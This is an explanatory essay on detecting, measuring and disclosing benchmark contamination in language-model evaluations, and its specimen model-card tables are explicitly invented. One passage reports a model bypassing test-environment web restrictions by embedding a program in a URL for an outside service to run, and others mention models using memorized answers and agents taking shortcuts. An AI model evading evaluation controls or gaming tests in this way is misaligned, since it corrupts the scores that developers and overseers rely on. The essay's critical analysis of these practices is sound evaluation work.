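Any filter that compares wording will miss a question in different words. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions, which n-gram filters don't catch, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on the tests. Translated questions evade these filters just as well, since the Spanish version of an English question shares almost no n-grams with it.

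The problem has grown since then because developers now train on so much synthetic data, and the model that writes it may restate memorized test questions with new names and numbers. Synthetic data can also contain near-exact copies. About two thirds of the documents that the K2-Horizon filter removed came from four datasets, one of which was synthetic text about data science. *K2-Horizon* states that the filter would not find paraphrased or translated items, so its low contamination rates measure only close copying.

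Post-training data deserves the most careful search because it consists largely of questions with answers, as benchmarks do, and the model sees it last. Yet some developers don't search it at all. The worst-affected K2-Horizon dataset contained examples written for post-training. Reinforcement learning can also contaminate a model, because a training task can include a test question without its answer and still reward the model for finding the answer. Developers who filter only the pretraining data will miss this contamination. The MiST team avoided the problem by running the same filter, with the same settings, at every later stage of training.

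NVIDIA describes a better search in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The search first compares each post-training sample with every question from 30 benchmarks, using both shared n-grams and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings even if they share few words. A language model then classifies each of the closest pairs as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or merely similar in style. The pipeline deletes a sample only if this model finds severe contamination.

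To test the pipeline, NVIDIA made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, with changes ranging from typing errors to translations. It mixed them with a similar number of harmless texts on the same subjects. The judge flagged 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one harmless text. The pipeline removed 20,671 samples from the real data, about 0.09% of the total. These samples matched 6% of all the benchmark questions.

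These are good results, but a developer can't claim its data is clean if its filter misses one in five or one in eight altered questions. NVIDIA also chose the alterations itself, and real paraphrases may be harder to recognize. I would rather see a model card report a measured miss rate than a more precise figure for the amount removed. Any developer can measure this rate by planting altered questions in its own data.

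If a developer uses a language model to filter out benchmark material, the card should also name that model. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of how AI models depend on one another, found that NVIDIA had used a small embedding model from Alibaba's Qwen family to remove samples that resembled problems from four coding benchmarks. A different embedding model would have kept and removed different samples.

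### Canary strings

Benchmark creators can make the search easier by placing a canary string, a unique marker that is typically a long random code, in every file of a benchmark. A developer can then delete any document that contains the string without comparing questions. The string also helps detect contamination, because a model that can recite it has probably trained on a file that contained it. The idea was introduced with BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

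Canary strings work only while they stay attached to the questions. Someone who copies one question into a forum post will usually not copy the canary, and anyone can remove it on purpose. Zhang and colleagues add that many benchmarks have no canary, and that the raw material behind a test, such as the exam it came from, circulates without one. Canaries can also cause false alarms, because an article about them may quote one without including any questions.

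For these reasons, filtering on canary strings is worth doing but is a weak substitute for searching the training data for the benchmark questions. A model card should state which strings the developer filtered on and whether the developer has checked if the finished model can produce them.

### DeepSeek's six million texts

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that, for its reasoning model R1, it removed about six million texts in mathematics alone that it might otherwise have used for pretraining. This figure is often hard to trace because the paper exists in two versions. It appears in an appendix to the longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which DeepSeek released itself. The main text of the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives no count of removed texts.

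DeepSeek removed any web page, code file or other piece of text that shared 10 consecutive tokens or words with an evaluation question or a reference solution. It applied the same filter to post-training data, and took its mathematical examples and reinforcement learning tasks only from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledges in the appendix that the filter cannot catch paraphrases, so benchmarks released before 2024 may still be contaminated.

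The appendix doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the six million removals reflect thorough cleaning or an alarming amount of contamination. It gives no total to compare the figure with and no breakdown by benchmark. A single ten-word match was enough for removal, and a phrase of that length, such as "find the number of positive integers n such that the", could begin thousands of unrelated mathematics problems. The K2-Horizon filter, which required much closer matches, removed fewer than 100,000 documents for 18 benchmarks. The difference between the two counts may be due more to the matching rules than to the data.

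DeepSeek still deserves credit for stating the rule, the stages and the main weakness of the method. It could also have checked a sample of the deleted texts by hand to estimate how many of the six million really contained test questions.

### What the card should state

Five items would let a reader judge the work:

- The benchmarks the developer searched for, with versions, and whether it searched for questions, answers or both.
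- The full rule: normalization, length of the n-grams, threshold, what the threshold is a share of, and the name of any model that helped to decide.
- The training stages and data sources that the search covered.
- The amount removed for each benchmark and each source, with the total searched and an estimate of false matches.
- The benchmarks that the developer never searched for, and any matches that it found but left in.

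Developers are most likely to omit the last item. The K2-Horizon team searched for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reported results. That choice is defensible, and *K2-Horizon* discloses it, but someone else may later test the model on one of the other benchmarks. Without a warning, they would reasonably assume that "decontaminated" covered that benchmark too. Publishing the match counts for every benchmark searched would solve this with almost no extra work.

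All of this should be in one place. The audit of model dependencies found such details scattered across model cards, dataset cards and figure captions. It also describes how MegaMath, a public mathematics dataset, has released files that record the decontamination for each benchmark. Linking to files like these from a card would be a good alternative.

### Specimen entry for the example model

The example model's training data contains 100 of the coding benchmark's 500 problems, so this entry has to explain why the filter didn't remove them. All details are invented.

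| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks searched | 24, including the 500-problem coding benchmark. An attached file gives names and versions. Test questions and reference answers only; practice questions stayed in. |
| Normalization | Lower case, standardized characters, no punctuation. |
| Rule for all data searched | Runs of 8 tokens. The filter deleted a document if it contained at least 60% of a question's n-grams, or at least 80% of the n-grams of an answer longer than 30 tokens. Questions shorter than 8 tokens had to match exactly. |
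| Second search, post-training only | A named embedding model shortlisted similar texts, and the developer's previous model judged them. |
| Canary strings | The filter deleted every document containing one of 9 listed strings. The finished model did not reproduce any of them in 1,000 attempts each. |
| Data covered | All text used in pretraining and all post-training data. |
| Data not covered | The 3 trillion tokens of code used in pretraining. A trial run flagged too much routine code, and the developer skipped the search to keep to its schedule. |
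| Removed from pretraining text | 92,000 of about 9 billion documents (0.001%). In a hand-checked sample of 500, 85 were false matches. |
| Removed from post-training data | 5,500 of 5 million examples (0.11%): 3,100 by n-grams and 2,400 by the second search. The attached file gives counts for each benchmark. |
| Test of the filter | Of 1,000 reworded or translated questions planted in a copy of the data, the n-gram rule found 110 and the second search found 820. Reworded questions in the pretraining data therefore probably remain. |
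| Found but left in | After training, the developer ran the n-gram rule on the code and found 100 of the coding benchmark's 500 problems, with their solutions. It did not retrain the model. |
| Never searched for | Every benchmark outside the attached list, including two with scores in this card: a law exam and a translation test, both added after the filter had run. |

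## Measuring how far contamination affected the scores

A developer that finds benchmark questions in its training data after training a model can rarely afford to retrain it, but can estimate how much those questions raised the score. Developers usually do this by scoring the model separately on those questions and on the rest of the benchmark.

### Calculating a clean score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a search of the training data flags 80 of them. The model gets 90% of the flagged items right and 70% of the others.

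| Items | Correct | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 366 | 73.2% | 2.0 points |
| 80 flagged | 72 | 90.0% | 3.4 points |
| 420 unflagged | 294 | 70.0% | 2.2 points |

The clean score is 70.0%, which is 3.2 points below the headline score. The standard error is roughly how far a score would move if the benchmark's creators had happened to pick other questions of the same kind. For a score *p* on *n* items it is

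$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This formula treats the questions as independent, so it understates the error when many of them share a reading passage or a software project. Developers often run a benchmark five times and average the results, which reduces the randomness from the model's answers but adds no new questions.

It is tempting to compare the 3.2-point difference with the two standard errors of about 2 points and put it down to chance. But the headline score and the clean score share 420 answers, so most of their error is common to both. The two groups that don't overlap are the flagged and the unflagged items, and the difference in the headline depends on the gap between them:

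$$S_{\text{all}}-S_{\text{clean}}=f\,(S_{\text{flagged}}-S_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *f* is the flagged share of the benchmark, 80/500 or 0.16. The gap is 20 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{3.35^2+2.24^2}$, or 4.0. Multiplying both by 0.16 gives a difference of 3.2 points with a standard error of 0.6. The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

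### Easier questions can produce the same gap

Besides contamination, question difficulty remains a possible explanation, because the questions people copy most are often short, famous or standard ones, which may be easier even for a model that has never seen them.

One check is to run a second model that could not have seen the benchmark, such as one whose training data ended before the benchmark came out. Suppose this model gets 64 of the 80 flagged items right (80%) and 273 of the other 420 (65%). It shows a 15-point gap without contamination, so only the remaining 5 of the original 20 points could be due to contamination. Contamination would then have inflated the headline score by 0.16 × 5, or 0.8 points.

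Even this estimate is very uncertain. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the 5-point figure is about 6.5, so the results are consistent with anything from no inflation to nearly 3 points of inflation. The comparison also works best with a model of similar ability, but such a model is usually just as recent and trained on the same web pages.

The flagged questions can also be harder than average. Contamination might then raise the score on them only to the level of the other questions, and the developer would see no gap and wrongly conclude that contamination had not inflated the score.

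N-gram filters miss reworded questions, so some of the 420 unflagged items may not be clean. If 40 of them were reworded copies and the model got 36 of those right, its score on the other 380 would be 258/380, or 67.9%. False matches put ordinary questions in the flagged group, which makes the gap between the two groups look smaller. Developers should therefore publish the clean score at several matching thresholds, with the number of items left at each.

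### What outsiders can test without the data

**Freshly written tests.** Researchers can write new questions that match an old benchmark in style and difficulty, then compare a model's scores on the two. The best-known early example is GSM1k (2024), a set of about a thousand new school arithmetic problems modeled on the public test GSM8k. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

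Anthropic used a small version of this method in April 2026 on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. A search had shown that most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs were in the training data of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic altered 100 items by hand, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, and so did one model each from Google and OpenAI.

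That is good evidence against a large effect from memorized answers. But a score in the 80s on 100 items has a standard error of three to four points. All three models also improved, which suggests that the altered items were slightly easier, and this could hide a small inflation. Where the chart stayed the same, a model could still benefit from having seen it before.

A freshly written test can show that a model's high benchmark score does not carry over to new questions, but not why. The developer may have trained the model on the benchmark's questions, or only tuned it to their style.

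**Items dated after the data cutoff.** A question that did not exist when the developer collected its data cannot be in that data. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on March 21 and 22, after the cutoff for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported a score of 97.6%, against 42.3% for its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Memorized solutions can't explain that result. The contest has only six problems, however, and two of the three AI judges that graded the proofs were Anthropic's own models. (The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault with 58 of the 60 proofs.)

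This method needs a precise cutoff. Anthropic gives the knowledge cutoff of Claude Mythos 5.1 only as June 2026, and it tested the model on 49 mathematics problems taken from the abstracts of papers posted that month. The model scored 91% without tools. Anthropic acknowledged that some contamination "cannot be ruled out" and that it had not checked for overlap, although searching the training data for 49 abstracts would have taken little work.

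Dated tests also become less useful over time. Zhang and colleagues point out that each new generation of models trains on more recent data, and that continually adding new questions to a benchmark makes it harder to compare scores from different years.

A completion test gives a model the benchmark's name and the opening words of a question. If the model continues the question almost word for word, and the continuation is long and distinctive, it has almost certainly trained on that text. Failing the test is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question.

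**Word probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every word in a text. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, while a text from the model's training data contains fewer. The researcher flags a question if even its least likely words have fairly high probabilities. A flag is only suggestive, since formulaic questions are also easy to predict. The method requires a service that reveals the probabilities.

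The **order test** relies on the fact that benchmark files list their questions in a fixed order, which is usually arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. The researcher measures the probability of the whole list in its published order, then does the same for, say, 99 random shuffles. Without contamination, the published order would have a 1% chance of being the most likely of the 100. Of the probability tests, only this one gives a proper error rate. It can show that the model trained on the file, but not which questions the model memorized, and it will miss contamination if the questions entered the training data one at a time.

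Benchmarks sometimes contain broken tasks, which nobody could solve as set, perhaps because a file is missing. A correct answer to one is hard to explain without memorization. Zhang and colleagues cite the research group Transluce, which found that Claude 3.5 solved broken hacking exercises by giving answers it had memorized.

Some of these methods detect a text only if it appeared often enough in the training data. None of the last four measures how many points the contamination added, which is what readers most want to know. Outsiders can use them to detect false assurances, but a developer with access to the data has little excuse for relying on them alone.

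### How Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview

Most of the analysis in Anthropic's April 2026 card concerns three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software and automatic tests check whether its fixes work. The official fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. Anthropic had tried to filter them out but still saw signs of memorization in all three versions. In one case the model devised, implemented and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one, including its exact helper functions.

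The check worked as follows:

1. A Claude model compared each patch with the official one and estimated, from 0 to 1, the probability that the patch came from memory. It looked for identical code where other approaches would have worked, and for comments with the same distinctive wording. Its instructions were to discount similarities that any competent programmer would produce.
2. A simpler rule flagged patches that repeated much of the official patch's comments word for word.
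3. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models under comparison, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them.
4. Anthropic repeated the scoring across the full range of thresholds, from keeping every problem to keeping almost none.

Before filtering, Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified (93.9% against 80.8%), by 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and by 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points, leaving at least 6 points on every benchmark. Mythos Preview also stayed ahead at stricter settings, until fewer than about 30 problems remained and the scores became too noisy to interpret. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement.

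The evidence supports that conclusion about the lead, but it supports the 93.9% score itself less strongly. As the filter loosened and let flagged problems back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic noted that this would be expected if the flagged problems were hard and Mythos Preview had memorized some of them. This is a real case of contamination among harder questions, where simply comparing flagged and unflagged scores could show no gap.

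The method has two opposing biases. It examines only the finished patch, so it would miss a model that had memorized which file to change but wrote its own fix. Failed patches rarely look like the official one, so the filter removes more successes than failures, which would lower the filtered score even if no model had memorized anything. Anthropic called its detectors "imperfect" but gave no error rate. It could have estimated the false-alarm rate by running the same check on problems written after the data cutoff.

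The card is also inconsistent about SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic reports signs of memorization in it, then a few pages later describes it as free of public leaks of the official solutions. An outside analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, put Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the general trend on SWE-bench Pro, compared with a month or two on many other good benchmarks, and raised memorization as a possible concern.

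Anthropic left out its score on MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about pictures. It found the test's images in textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. It could not repeat the CharXiv method because few of the questions have variants of similar difficulty, except those about charts and figures, which are a small and unrepresentative part of the test. It was reasonable to leave out the score and to explain why, since readers might otherwise suspect a developer of hiding a bad result. But Anthropic could have published the share of images it found, which it described only as "a large fraction".

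Some answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, had leaked online and had probably entered the training data. To estimate how much the model had memorized, Anthropic tested it without web access and without letting it reason before answering. It still got 24.0% right. Some of its longer answers showed deduction, so Anthropic considered the 15.1% accuracy among short answers a better upper limit on memorization.

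The model's headline score on BrowseComp was 86.9%. If it had memorized 15.1% of the answers and got all of those questions right, its score on the remaining questions would be (86.9 − 15.1)/(100 − 15.1), or 84.6%. On that assumption, memorization added a little over two points. Subtracting the full 15.1 points would overstate the effect, because the model could have found many of those answers by searching.

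Anthropic's later cards contain less of this information, and it is more scattered. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on contamination, only remarks under individual benchmarks. By then, Anthropic had stopped listing SWE-bench Verified scores and had added DeepSWE, 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. Anthropic released the models' successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The outline in Mowshowitz's review of their card lists nothing on contamination. But it also omits the capability results, where Anthropic has usually put such remarks, so it doesn't show whether the full analysis has returned.

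### Answers found on the web during a test

A model with clean training data can still find the answers to a benchmark if it has web access during the test. Researchers discuss hard questions in papers and forum posts, and some people publish whole answer lists. Finding answers this way inflates the score for that run but doesn't change the model, so the developer can fix the problem by rerunning the test in conditions where the model can't look up the answers.

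Anthropic describes its precautions for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across dozens of subjects. It blocks sites known to discuss the questions, both in the search tool and in the tool that opens pages, and lists them in an appendix. A second Claude model checks every transcript and flags any in which the model seems to have retrieved an answer from such a source. Anthropic marks the confirmed cases as wrong.

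By September, Anthropic had added a further restriction, after finding in internal testing that a model could get around the existing controls. If the page-opening tool accepted any address, a model could write a program into an address and have a public web service run it outside the test environment, where the program could request any page. For Fable 5.1, it limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results and links on pages the model had opened.

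These precautions are sensible, but a blocklist covers only the sites somebody has noticed, and the reviewing model can miss a leaked answer on a page that never names the benchmark. Publishing the score without tools helps a little, because leaked answers found through search can hardly account for more than the gain from tools. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, and Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% and 65.0%. Legitimate searching presumably accounts for much of these gains.

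Anthropic did not report how many answers it re-graded in either case, though that number would be more useful than the list of sites. A developer that re-graded 3 answers out of 2,500 has a small problem, but one that re-graded 200 should worry about others its reviewer missed.

### Reporting overlap with every public score

Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish overlap statistics, or the training data itself, with every public benchmark score, much as statisticians report confidence intervals with their results. Developers would choose how to measure overlap and would have to cover only the benchmarks they report.

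To see how common this already was, they examined the leading models of 30 developers, counting only results published before September 1, 2024. They read each developer's papers and web pages, searched them for words such as "contamination" and "overlap", and gave each model a score of 1 or 0. A model scored 1 if its training data was public, or if the developer reported a specific overlap figure for its public benchmarks and clearly explained how it calculated that figure. Filtering the benchmarks out of the training data could count as an overlap of zero.

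Nine of the 30 models passed. Four had open training data, including Ai2's OLMo, and five had published a method and statistics: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple Intelligence. The researchers invited every developer that had scored 0 to object or supply more information, which led to new disclosures for three models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google had given too little detail about its method. The researchers found no analysis for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

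Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is lenient, and they did not judge whether any developer's method was good. GPT-4 passed, even though the paper's leading example of a false assurance is OpenAI's claim about GPT-4 and Codeforces. The survey therefore measures whether developers reported something meaningful about overlap, not whether their scores were free of contamination. It is also more than two years old, and newer models have replaced every model in it.

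By the same standard, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview would be a large improvement on its reporting for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but still fall short of the proposal. It explains its methods well but has no overlap figure for several public benchmarks in the results table, such as the science test GPQA Diamond.

Each developer would count overlap differently, so the figures would not be comparable, as Zhang and colleagues accept. They first proposed a standard procedure with shared benchmarks and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but most developers had too little incentive to adopt it. Accepting any clearly described method seems right as a first step, because readers can then discount a figure that comes from a weak search.

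A single overlap figure counts leaked questions together with stock exam phrases and quotations from news stories or books. Zhang and colleagues prefer the term "train-test overlap" to "contamination" partly because overlap is not always bad. Reports should therefore give the clean score alongside the overlap figure, to show whether the overlap made any difference.

### Specimen entry for the example model

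The flagged items are the 100 coding problems that the developer found in the pretraining code. All figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Headline score | 400 of 500 (80.0%), standard error 1.8 points. |
| Flagged items | 100 of 500. The model solved 96 (96.0%). |
| Clean score | 304 of 400 (76.0%), standard error 2.1 points. |
| Difference | 4.0 points, 95% interval 2.9 to 5.1. |
| Other thresholds | Requiring 80% of a question's n-grams to match instead of 60% flags 83 problems and gives a clean score of 76.7% (320 of 417). Requiring 40% flags 131 and gives 75.1% (277 of 369). |
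| Check for easier items | An older open model, whose training data ended before any of the 500 problems appeared, solved 62 of the 100 flagged problems and 216 of the other 400 (54%). Its 8-point gap suggests that the flagged problems are easier. After allowing for this, contamination added an estimated 2.4 points to the headline score (95% interval about 0 to 4.8). |
| New problems | 200 problems from the same twelve projects, all from after the data cutoff of March 31, 2026. The model solved 148 (74.0%, standard error 3.1 points). The older model solved 110 (55.0%), close to its 55.6% on the original 500, so the two sets seem about equally hard. |
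| Completion test | Given the first half of each problem, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word for 31 of the 100 flagged problems and 3 of the other 400. The clean score still counts those 3. |
| Web access | None for the coding benchmark. One other test, of 300 research questions, allowed web search with 41 sites blocked. A reviewing model flagged 9 transcripts, and staff confirmed that 6 contained leaked answers. Marking those 6 as wrong lowered the score from 64.0% to 62.0%, which is the figure in this card. |
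| Other benchmarks | An attached file gives the flagged items and clean score for all 24 benchmarks searched. The law exam and the translation test have no overlap figures. |
| Known weakness | The search of the code looked only for close copies. Reworded problems may remain among the 400, so the true clean score could be lower than 76.0%. |

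## Stating which benchmarks were known during development

A developer can remove every copy of a benchmark from its training data and still publish a score that overstates what the model can do. The people who build a model know which benchmarks they will report, and that knowledge can raise the scores in four ways:

- They test several versions of the model on the benchmark and release the best one.
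- They train on practice questions that the benchmark's creators published for that purpose.
- They build training tasks that resemble the benchmark.
- They have private access to questions that other developers can't see.

None of this is necessarily cheating. Most benchmarks with practice questions allow developers to train on them, and a company that never tested its model before release would build a worse one. But a search for leaked test items won't detect any of this, so readers depend on the developer to disclose it.

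### How picking the best version raises a score

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would correctly answer exactly half of all possible questions of a certain kind. On a benchmark of 500 such questions, each version's score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the ten errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or 3.4 points, above the true value. A developer that publishes the highest score should therefore expect to report about 53.4% for a model whose true accuracy is 50%.

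Versions of one model make correlated errors, however. If the benchmark happens to contain many questions that suit all ten versions, all ten scores rise together, and this has no effect on which version wins. Only the part of the error that differs between versions matters. If the errors of any two versions have correlation $\rho$, the expected excess is

$$1.54\times\text{SE}\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

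A correlation of 0.75 cuts the excess in half, to 1.7 points.

| Versions tested | Expected excess, independent errors | Expected excess, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

These figures assume that the versions are equally good. If one is better, part of its lead is real and the bias is smaller. The simplest disclosure is the average score of all the versions beside the winner's score, since the gap between them is a rough upper limit on the bias. Testing the winner on fresh questions is better still, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over.

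*BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take shortcuts in machine learning tasks, describes how repeatedly querying the same held-out questions passes information about the test to the model, even when no test data enters the training set.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over picking the best version concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings similar to those used in chess.

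*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the version they chose. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

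The researchers also tried it themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.)

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can still benefit from this noise by picking the highest of 27 scores.

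*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena disagree more about the size of the benefit. The paper reports its own simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

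In the experiment with identical copies, each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way. If those were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points. The best of 27 equally good versions with independent errors would then start about 20 points too high. This rough estimate is much closer to LMArena's than to 100 points, but 20 points is still enough to pass several competitors.

LMArena also said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Willison, a software blogger, complained that LMArena's first reply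 on social media had ignored the central point that companies could hide all their lower scores.

LMArena's best argument is that new visitors keep voting, so the effect of a lucky early score fades. A fixed benchmark keeps the same 500 questions, so no new data corrects a lucky score, and it stays in the model card permanently.

### Practicing for the kind of test

Developers can also raise a score by training on tasks like those in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by testing 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. They compared models from before and after November 2023 because around then developers began to report practices such as adding questions and answers to the pretraining data or choosing the data mix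 by its effect on benchmark scores.

To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the amount of pretraining computation, $c_e$ is the amount at which models start to beat guessing, *r* is the score from guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\alpha$ is how fast scores rise with computation. The important number is $\theta$, the advantage of newer models at equal computation, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

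The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and $\theta$ fell to half a point on both tests, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They checked this explanation by giving the extra training to older models only. These models then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than untouched copies, similar to the newer models' advantage. Giving both groups another round of training removed the difference.

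A further experiment makes contamination an unlikely explanation. On two other tests, one of school science and one of common sense, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each model on the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. If they had memorized the questions, they should have led in both formats, so they seem to have been better at multiple choice.

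After the adjustment, the apparent progress since November 2023 for a given amount of computation shrank about sixfold. The scores had partly measured preparation, which a fairly small amount of training could supply to any of these models. The newer models' gains could still be useful, since people may prefer a model that needs no extra preparation. The models are old now, and the result may not hold for the harder benchmarks that developers report today.

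Suitable training data for the adjustment can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, avoid this problem with two steps of reinforcement learning. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and is rewarded for giving the answer it gives most often. When Wang and Heckel split a benchmark in half and trained on one half, scores on the other half were almost the same, so the model was not just fitting particular questions.

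They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led the base model by 27 points on average, and nearly all of that lead disappeared. One exception, a version that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much stronger R1 model, kept its advantage. So some training for a kind of test does produce lasting skill, but readers can't tell from a score alone which training did.

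Adjustments like these require permission to train the model further, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models. The developers of those models would have to make the adjustments themselves or at least describe how they prepared the models for benchmarks.

This practice can start in pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, training a classifier to apply that ranking to the whole collection, and keeping the top 10% of the text. A developer could do this without including any test questions in the training data.

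It is also common in training for agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. The comparison covered copied text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is a thorough search for reused tasks, but it can't show whether somebody designed the training tasks with Terminal-Bench in mind, so the developer has to state that.

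### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI training set

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize, which organizes the benchmark, reported these scores in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and noted that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training set.

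The rules allowed OpenAI to train o3 on the public puzzles, and the 100 puzzles behind the headline score were not among them. Critics disputed the comparison with models that had not been trained on the public puzzles. An OpenAI employee replied that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no further tuning for the benchmark. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without them, so it could not say how much they had helped.

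The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 does not supply that missing test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not directly trained this model on ARC-AGI, and that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. But it was also a different model, tuned for chat, and it had less computation available for each puzzle. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop does not show how much the training puzzles contributed.

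The second post also describes the training material as 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include puzzles outside the public training set. The earlier wording is more specific and probably correct. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by stating in a model card which set it used and how many puzzles. To answer the critics, it would also have needed to train a comparable model, perhaps a smaller one, without the puzzles.

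### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult math problems from the research organization Epoch AI, which left them unpublished to keep them out of training data. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has access to the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI was still finishing that set when it published the explanation, after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known of the funding.

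In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that the problems would not be used for training. OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out". The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test on the holdout set.

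None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that promises not to train on them can still read them before deciding which subjects to train the model on, or use them to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, which would rule out both uses, but outsiders had no way to check this.

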